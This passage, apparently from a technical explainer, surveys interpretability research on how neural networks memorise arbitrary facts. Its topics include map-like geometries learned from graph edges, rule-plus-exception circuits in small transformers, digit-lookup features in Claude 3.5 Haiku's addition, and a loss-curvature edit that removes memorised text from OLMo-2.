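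The circle's flaw is that every node matches itself best. Trained networks often corrected this with a zigzag, an extra direction in which neighbours lie on opposite sides. To add a zigzag to the ring, we can label the nodes +1 and −1 alternately and subtract half the product of two nodes' labels from their score. The scores for 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps become 0.5, 1, −1 and −0.5. Neighbours now rank first, but nodes three steps apart outscore nodes two steps apart, so the scores no longer reflect distance. A probe could still recover the circle from the vectors. When the researchers added training examples that linked each node to itself, the zigzag mostly disappeared because the correction was no longer necessary.

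### Four explanations that fall short

The researchers tested several obvious explanations, partly on small graphs such as a ring of 15 nodes and a four-by-four grid.

Networks trained only on edges also had unusually similar representations for the leaf and first node of each path, which suggests that the network did not need the path questions to build a map. The pattern was very strong in Mamba. An edge-only transformer that was then trained on path questions briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before deteriorating.

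On the small graphs, networks with frozen random vectors and one trainable weight matrix learned every edge, so a lookup table can fit in the network. The same networks formed a geometry when the researchers let the vectors change, even without weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The geometry on these graphs therefore doesn't depend on a lookup table being too large for the network or on regularisation penalising it.

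Gradient descent seems to find the table more easily than the map. A wide network with frozen vectors learned the table in two steps, while a geometry took roughly 100 to 200 steps to form. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for a geometry to form. The geometry appeared at rates of 0.01 and below. Still, the difference in learning rates probably explains only part of such a large gap.

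Finally, a map is not always a shorter description of the edges than a table. For a ring of 15 nodes, a table listing the node after each one takes 15 × log₂15, or about 59 bits. A map needs two coordinates for each node. If each coordinate can take about half as many values as there are nodes, as the researchers assumed, the map takes about 87 bits. A table that records both directions takes more space than the map, but geometries also formed in small transformers that were trained on only one direction.

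A geometry doesn't always form. One comparison on the ring of 15 used a low learning rate and no regularisation, and varied only the size of the random starting vectors. Small vectors led to a weak geometry. Vectors about 50 times larger stayed nearly at right angles to one another, and the network stored the edges in its weight matrix. A higher learning rate, weight decay or dropout brought the geometry back. The optimiser therefore influences which kind of memory forms, although "the table is harder to find" doesn't explain it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say that a subtler pressure, such as a preference for solutions whose error changes little when the weights move, might explain the result.

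### How a map can emerge from a table of neighbours

Their explanation instead comes from a simpler network based on Node2Vec, a method for turning graphs into vectors. The network has one vector for each node and scores pairs of nodes by the dot product of their vectors. It has no separate weight matrix, so it can't store an associative memory in the usual way. Its maps were much cleaner than the transformers'.

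The explanation relies on eigenvectors, which for a graph are patterns of numbers on the nodes. If we replace each node's number in such a pattern with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, the pattern keeps its shape but is multiplied by a constant, its eigenvalue. The six-node ring has four kinds of pattern:

| Pattern around the ring | Eigenvalue | Initial rate of change in training |
|---|---|---|
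| Same number everywhere | 2 | 0 |
| One wave | 1 | −1 |
| Two waves | −1 | −3 |
| Alternating +1 and −1 | −2 | −4 |

The one-wave patterns, a cosine and a sine, are the two coordinates of the circle. The table of neighbours is a weighted sum of all four kinds of pattern, so a network can get the map from the table by filtering out the rougher patterns. The smooth patterns carry information about distant nodes because they change little from one node to the next.

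The last column of the table follows from the training rule. Let V contain the node vectors as rows, A the table of neighbours and P the probabilities that the network gives to each answer. D⁻¹ divides each row of A by that node's number of neighbours. With learning rate η, one training step changes V by

ΔV = ηCV, where C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

If the random starting vectors are large enough, each node at first assigns nearly all the probability to itself, so P is close to the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of C are then the rates in the table. The alternating pattern fades fastest and the single wave slowest. As the vectors become more alike, the rates rise towards zero. The single wave's rate reaches zero before those of the rougher patterns, so the wave stops fading while it is still strong. The uniform pattern also survives, but it can't distinguish between nodes.

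In the experiments, networks with 100 dimensions ended up using only two for the ring of 15 and the grid. Earlier explanations of such maps had assumed a narrow layer, explicit regularisation or training on multi-step relations, none of which was present here. The mathematical argument is incomplete because it assumes that the patterns stay the same throughout training, which the researchers observed but did not prove.

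It also can't explain why a deeper network would learn a geometric map rather than a lookup table, because the simple network couldn't learn a lookup table. The researchers conjecture that transformers have the same bias towards smooth patterns, mixed with some associative memory. Why the bias usually outweighs the associative memory is an open question.

### Is memorising a graph pure memorisation?

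Memorising a graph with edges in both directions is not a pure memorisation task, because anyone who has seen that A leads to B can work out that B leads to A. Even with edges in one direction, the examples are not fully independent. Someone who knows that a graph is a ring and has seen every edge except one can infer that the missing edge joins the two loose ends. When many edges are missing, though, the rest give little information about any particular one.

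The path questions are much further from the definition, because their answers all follow from the memorised edges. The path-star experiment as a whole is therefore a generalisation task built on arbitrary facts. Each edge is arbitrary, but the edges share nodes, so the graph has relations that no single edge contains.

These relations also provide relevant macrofeatures. Knowing that a node lies on path 7 narrows its possible neighbours from about 50,000 to five: the four other nodes on that path and the root. The node's name doesn't indicate its path, so a network has to construct this property from the edges it memorises. Once constructed, the property is shared by several nodes and helps determine their neighbours.

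The experiments therefore refute the broad claim that a network that only has to recall arbitrary facts will represent nothing beyond them, but not the narrower claim that pure lookup has no intermediate concepts. The networks trained on edges alone never had to answer a path question, so a table of edges would have been enough for their task. The argument that a network won't represent what it doesn't need fails more clearly here than it did for the letter c in Ravichander and colleagues' strings, because that letter was already in the input.

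A test on the ring of 15 also suggests that the map is sufficient for recall. The researchers restricted a trained network's middle layer so that it could strengthen, weaken or reverse directions in the node vectors but not mix them. The network still scored every node's two neighbours above all other nodes. The network that had formed an associative memory failed this test.

A table of independent pairs should give a different result. Suppose the only edges are A–B, C–D and E–F. Every pattern that gives partners the same number has eigenvalue 1, and every pattern that gives them opposite numbers has eigenvalue −1. A preference for smooth patterns might put partners together, but it gives no reason to put one of the other pairs closer to A and B. If the three pairs sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each node scores 1 with its partner and −0.5 with all four others, so the vectors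 encode only which nodes are partners. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider associative memory a sufficient account of disjoint facts.

Many real tables lie between these cases, because different questions share an answer. In the athletes task, a preference for smooth patterns would probably group players by sport. That grouping would be easy to describe, but it would represent only the answer.

### Stored vectors and the steps that read them

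Structure in the stored vectors is different from structure in the steps that retrieve an answer. In the ring, the positions on the circle are meaningful, but the network recalls an edge by taking a dot product, without representing any intermediate concept. The positions are also in the token embeddings, before any hidden layer acts.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) examined both kinds of structure in networks trained on random tables. They used 4,096 subjects and 2 to 16 relations, such as "was born in" or "worked in". For each relation, they matched subjects to answers at random, using every answer exactly once. The seen facts therefore helped with unseen ones only by ruling out answers already taken.

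In their theoretical design, a subject's vector has one block of numbers for each relation, containing the code for the answer. Suppose the code for Boston is (1, 0) and the code for New York is (0, 1). If Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, his vector is (1, 0 | 0, 1). When the question is about his birthplace, the MLP layer can subtract 1 from every number in the other block and apply a ReLU. This leaves (1, 0 | 0, 0), so the answer is Boston.

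Trained networks learned something similar. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a linear map from subject vectors to answer vectors, then tested it on subjects they had left out. In networks with enough dimensions, the maps found nearly all the answers. Because those answers were random, the maps could succeed only if the subject vectors contained them in a format shared across subjects. When the researchers froze the subject vectors at random values, large enough networks still learned all the facts, but the maps did no better than chance.

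The MLP layer had learned a general method. The researchers generated new random tables, calculated subject vectors that encoded the new answers and left the rest of the network unchanged. The network then answered many of the new questions correctly, which it could not have done if the layer had stored the original facts.

The errors of networks with too few dimensions fit this account. With 16 relations, between 78% and 84% of their wrong answers were correct facts about the subject but for a different relation, such as Jack's workplace instead of his birthplace. Chance would produce about 0.4%.

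We can therefore describe this retrieval step without listing any facts, as "select the answer to the relation in the question". That is more readable structure than anyone found in the athlete circuit. But the step works because each subject's vector, such as Jack's, already contains all the answers about that subject, so the lookup has moved into the embedding table.

In a language model, the closest equivalent would be the multi-token embeddings that Nanda and colleagues proposed, which the early layers assemble for whole names. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for similar vectors in pretrained models, in the hidden state at the last token of each name. On benchmark facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that the models knew, linear probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer would have been right 14% to 18% of the time. The probes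 did best about three quarters of the way through the models. The answers are therefore available in a linear form, but Ravfogel and colleagues did not test whether the pretrained models retrieve them with the same kind of selector.

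## Language models that mix rules with memorised cases

Most of what a language model learns lies between a table of random pairs and a rule such as addition modulo 113. Naming the mother of a country's president requires two arbitrary facts and a general method for joining them. School arithmetic combines a rule for carrying with a memorised table of single-digit sums. Even reciting a passage word for word relies partly on rules, because grammar limits which words can come next.

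In some tasks, such as forming plurals, a rule of thumb covers most cases. For these tasks, the argument about pure lookup suggests that the hidden layers should contain readable states for the rule but not for the exceptions.

That argument doesn't show how the network combines the rule with the memorised cases. A network could recognise an exception early and skip the rule, or it could apply the rule every time and replace the result at the end. In the second case, the network would have readable states even while recalling an arbitrary answer.

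### Right answers behind memorised wrong ones

*Reason to Rote* tested these possibilities by training small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with wrong answers for 5% of the training examples. In one task, the network added two numbers between 1000 and 4999. The training set had 40,000 sums, and 2,000 of them had a random answer that differed from the true sum in every digit, so a carrying error could not produce it.

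The other task used questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data also stated separately that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, so the right answer is Helen. The researchers replaced the answers to 320 of the 6,400 training questions with randomly chosen people.

The addition network learned the rule before the exceptions. By step 4,000, it gave the true sum for nearly all the mislabelled examples, although it had never seen those sums with the right answers. After about step 5,000, it began giving the memorised wrong answers instead. By the end of training, it reproduced almost all the training labels, both right and wrong, and answered almost all new sums correctly. Image networks trained on partly random labels learn in the same order, while grokking networks memorise first.

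The researchers then looked for both answers in the trained network's hidden layers. They used the "logit lens", which applies the network's own output weights to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. A trained probe would have been misleading because it could memorise a small lookup table of its own. For example, if the two numbers begin with 3 and 4, their sum begins with 7 or 8, so a probe that only memorised pairs of first digits would be right about half the time.

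For the mislabelled examples, the logit lens gave these results for the first digit of the answer:

| | True sum | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 2 | About 50% | About 10% |
| After layer 3 (the last) | About 0% | About 100% |

A sum in this task can begin with any of eight digits, so 10% is no better than guessing. The network had made a lot of progress towards the true sum before the wrong answer became readable at all. The same sequence appeared in a larger network that had the architecture of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B and was trained from random weights.

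The evidence from the questions about people is weaker. A linear probe at layer 5 of 8 identified the right person for just over 30% of the mislabelled questions it was tested on, where chance was 5%. The test set contained only about 64 questions, a fifth of the 320 that were mislabelled.

The addition network could also return to the rule partway through an answer. When the researchers supplied the first digit of the correct answer to a mislabelled sum, the network completed the remaining digits almost perfectly.

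### Whether the memorised answer depends on the rule

The true sum could be a leftover that the network doesn't need when recalling the memorised wrong answer, like the letter c that a probe could detect in Ravichander and colleagues' strings. To test this, the researchers compared the circuit for new questions with the circuit for memorised wrong answers.

The researchers found both circuits by edge attribution patching, which estimates how much an answer's score would change if one connection between two components carried the values it has for a different prompt. The method multiplies the difference between the two sets of values by the rate at which the score changes with them. They kept enough of the most important connections to recover 90% to 99% of the difference in score between the prompts.

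The two circuits overlapped heavily, and the one for memorised answers often contained all of the other. But two computations can use the same connections to carry different information. In the addition network, the circuit for memorised answers also had so many connections that it would probably have contained most of any smaller circuit.

Removing an intermediate result is a better test. For the question about Adam, the researchers used a form of amnesic probing to delete Drew from the residual stream, repeating the deletion until a new probe could identify the linking person less than 10% of the time. This made the model substantially worse at reproducing the memorised wrong answers, especially when done at layer 2, but it reduced the model's ability to answer new questions correctly even more.

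Drew is therefore a meaningful intermediate state on the way to an arbitrary answer. But Drew alone can't explain why the network gives a particular wrong name. There were 20 possible linking people and 20 second relations, which makes 400 combinations for 8,000 questions. About 20 questions lead to "the crush of Drew", and on average fewer than one of them has a wrong answer in the training set. The network has to combine Drew with something specific to the question about Adam in order to give the wrong name there and still answer "Helen" to the others.

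The researchers also blocked the attention heads that bring in the person and the relations. This severely damaged correct answers on new questions but did less damage to memorised ones. They concluded that the network builds the wrong answers from many partial clues rather than looking them up. However, the experiment is evidence only against a lookup that fails whenever part of its key is missing. An associative memory would also keep working without part of the key, because it can retrieve an answer from a partial match.

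### A neuron with exceptions

Memorising changed single neurons in the addition network. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The training set contained the false sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the true answer is 7564). Before the network memorised this example, the neuron's output for it was 2.07, as expected for a sum in the upper range. Afterwards the output was 0.18. Across 200,000 sums outside the training set, the neuron kept the same broad pattern, but with noisier edges and scattered irregularities.

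*Reason to Rote* calls these small departures from a general pattern "outlier heuristics". To test whether they caused the wrong answers, the researchers ran the final network but replaced its MLP neurons' activations with those from before memorisation. Doing this in the higher layers removed much of the network's support for the memorised answers and hardly affected new sums.

A description of this neuron therefore needs both a short rule, "responds to sums in these two ranges", which also covers inputs the network has never seen, and a list of departures from that rule. This is roughly what one would expect from a task with a rule and exceptions, but here a single neuron contains both. In the corrupted modular arithmetic that Doshi and colleagues studied, the network used largely separate neurons for the rule and the random answers. That network had to memorise wrong answers to 35% of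 its training examples, compared with 5% here, which may partly explain the difference.

Lack of space probably does not explain why the rule and the exceptions share neurons. Recording which 2,000 sums are wrong, and their answers, takes about 36,000 bits, and a transformer of this size normally has around three million weights. The researchers suggest that training tends to reuse existing structure because small adjustments to it are enough to fit the wrong answers, but they did not test this explanation.

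### Adding with a table of final digits

In ordinary arithmetic, memorised cases can be part of the method instead of exceptions to it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a transcoder with up to 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP layers, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer. A diagram of these contributions for a single prompt is called an attribution graph.

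The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes, which work in parallel:

- One route deals with the final digits. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes features for "the sum ends in 5".
- The other route deals with size. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 promotes a feature for "the sum is near 92".

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together identify the right answer, although neither could alone.

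The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in an addition table. The model needs such entries because, as with athletes' names, adding separate contributions from the two inputs is not enough. A feature that did this and responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so an earlier feature has to detect particular pairs of digits.

To check what each feature does, the researchers plotted its activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots of features for final digits are regular grids, because final digits repeat every ten numbers. The researchers then set the features for the final digit 6 to the negative of their normal values, and the model answered 98, which has the final digit of 9 + 9. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if a separate route handles size. But when they did this to the features for the final digit 9,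 the model answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The two routes therefore describe the computation well in outline, but not exactly.

The model uses the same table entry in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, it had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. The feature for 6 and 9 was active, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

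### Why the table entries are readable

The model uses a property that a person can name, "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". The task in Nanda and colleagues' study of athletes' sports also involves looking up a pair, but nobody found a comparable property between the name and the sport.

Part of the reason is that each entry in the addition table covers many cases. Among the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99, 200 combine a final 6 with a final 9, whereas an entry for Michael Jordan covers one person. The feature for 6 and 9 is therefore a relevant macrofeature, which helps with sums the model has never seen. The table also has only 55 pairs of digits if the order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a model can easily have a separate feature for each pair and will use each one very often during training.

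The digits' shared structure makes the features readable only because of how we write numbers. A final 6 means the same thing in 36, 46 and 1956, so one small table works for an enormous number of sums. The table itself doesn't have to be regular. If its answers were shuffled arbitrarily, so that a final 6 and a final 9 gave a final 2, the feature for 6 and 9 would be just as easy to describe and just as useful for new sums in that arithmetic.

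In this picture, the model computes with a readable circuit that contains a lookup table. The circuit has meaningful states because the problem breaks down into final digits and sizes. Within the table, the feature for 6 and 9 leads directly to "ends in 5", and the graph shows no intermediate step like the angles in modular addition. However, a transcoder might split a smoother computation into separate entries, so the model's own method may be less like a table than the graph suggests.

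The results could also differ from those of the athlete study because the researchers used different tools. Nanda and colleagues examined neurons, while the Anthropic researchers examined transcoder features, which are usually easier to interpret. But the Anthropic researchers also used their method to study how a smaller, 18-layer model identifies Michael Jordan's sport, and that model had the same kinds of addition features.

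The later steps were readable, as they had been with the sparse autoencoder that Batson, Chen and Jones used. At the token "Jordan", where the lookup happens, the researchers found features for the name Michael, one for the pair "Michael Jordan", some for other celebrities, and some that also responded to unrelated things. One of these was more active for the word "synergy" than for Michael Jordan. With the same tool, looking up an athlete gave a microfeature and a jumble of other features, while addition gave entries that many sums share. This makes it more likely that the tasks themselves differ.

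The attribution graphs are incomplete, so they could be missing an uninterpretable part of the addition method. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku left a reconstruction error of about 22%, and the graphs don't explain why attention moves information from one token to another.

### Why memorised material looks flat on average

The loss-curvature method from the company Goodfire searches the weights for memorised material without interpreting any features. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give the mathematics and full results in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

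When a trained model is at a low point of its loss, moving its weights a small distance t in some direction raises the loss by about ½ct², where c is the curvature in that direction. Earlier research had linked memorisation to high curvature, because a small change to the weights can break a model's recall of a passage it has stored exactly.

That holds for one passage at a time, but the pattern reverses when one averages over a dataset. Suppose there are 1,000 texts. One direction in the weights matters only for a single memorised passage, and another belongs to a mechanism that every text uses:

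| | Curvature for the memorised passage | Curvature for each other text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction used by one passage | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Direction used by every text | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The direction that is a hundred times sharper for the memorised passage is ten times flatter on average. Different passages also depend on different directions, so their sharp directions don't reinforce one another.

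Calculating every curvature in a large model is impractical, since the full table has as many entries as the square of the number of weights. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs two much smaller tables for each weight matrix W. One, A, is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector that enters the matrix. The other, G, is the average of ggᵀ, where g measures how the loss responds to changes in the matrix's output. If vⱼ and μⱼ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A, and uᵢ and λᵢ are those of G, then

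W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

and the curvature for the component uᵢvⱼᵀ is approximately λᵢμⱼ. Each component detects one pattern in the input and writes one pattern to the output. Its curvature is high if the input pattern is strong across the dataset and the loss is sensitive to the output pattern.

The edit ranks the components by curvature, λᵢμⱼ, keeps the highest until their sum reaches a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, the total is 20, and a 60% threshold keeps only the first.

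Merullo and colleagues applied this threshold to three of the 32 MLP layers in OLMo-2 7B, a language model with publicly available training data. They calculated the curvatures from about 20 million tokens of text. The calculation doesn't require a list of memorised passages, but they used some known ones to choose which layers to edit.

### What the edit removed

Given the previous 64 tokens, the model could produce the next 48 exactly for 99.9% of a set of memorised passages before the edit and 3.4% after it. For a set of historical quotations that the researchers had not used to choose the layers, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

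The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell from 78% to 65% when it had to answer from memory, but only from 76% to 72% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. This suggests that the edit damaged the model's access to stored facts more than its ability to understand questions.

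The model's accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by only a few points on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the chief executives of companies. This fits the averaging argument, since few texts use a rare fact. But Merullo and colleagues ranked the kinds of fact by an indirect measure of frequency, taken from an earlier model with different training data.

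The edited model's losses in mathematics seem to come largely from arithmetic errors. In one word problem, it wrote the same reasoning as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, while its score on Boolean expressions, which require logic but no arithmetic, rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

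Accuracy also fell, from 70.8% to 62.4%, on a reasoning task that requires following directions to see whether they lead back to the start. That task may involve counting steps, which would make it partly arithmetic.

Merullo and colleagues also edited an image network that they had trained with random labels on 10% of its images. After the edit, the network gave the memorised label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edited network therefore classified the mislabelled images almost as accurately as new ones. Like the addition network in *Reason to Rote*, it had kept the ability to work out the right answer for examples whose wrong answers it had memorised.

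### Locating memorised content and reading it

None of this required interpreting the hidden states. The edit removes a huge number of components at once, selected by a numerical measure, and doesn't reveal which component helps store which passage. Goodfire describes large collections of memorised items as sharing a region of the curvature spectrum, whichever layers they are in. An engineer who knows that region can suppress the items without being able to read any of them.

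Merullo and colleagues also measured how strongly different texts activate the components. In the edited layers, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the components about 1.6 times as strongly as science benchmark questions did. Such comparisons helped predict which tasks the edit would damage, but they measure only the strength of activation, so two hidden states with entirely different meanings could give the same result.

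A flat direction affects the loss little on average, so it could hold either a memory or a precise mechanism that few texts need. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for arithmetic and cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark in which language models add numbers using trigonometry. Removing either that method or a memorised table of sums would produce wrong totals, so the edit can't show which one the model used.

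Arithmetic also shows that flatness poorly predicts whether a state is readable. The edit impaired OLMo-2's mathematics more than its factual recall, yet the features for pairs of final digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku are much easier to describe than anything found in the lookup of athletes' sports. These results come from different models, and the published experiments don't show whether OLMo-2 has similar digit features or whether the edit removes them. One could find out by training a transcoder on OLMo-2 and checking which of its addition features depend on the flat components.
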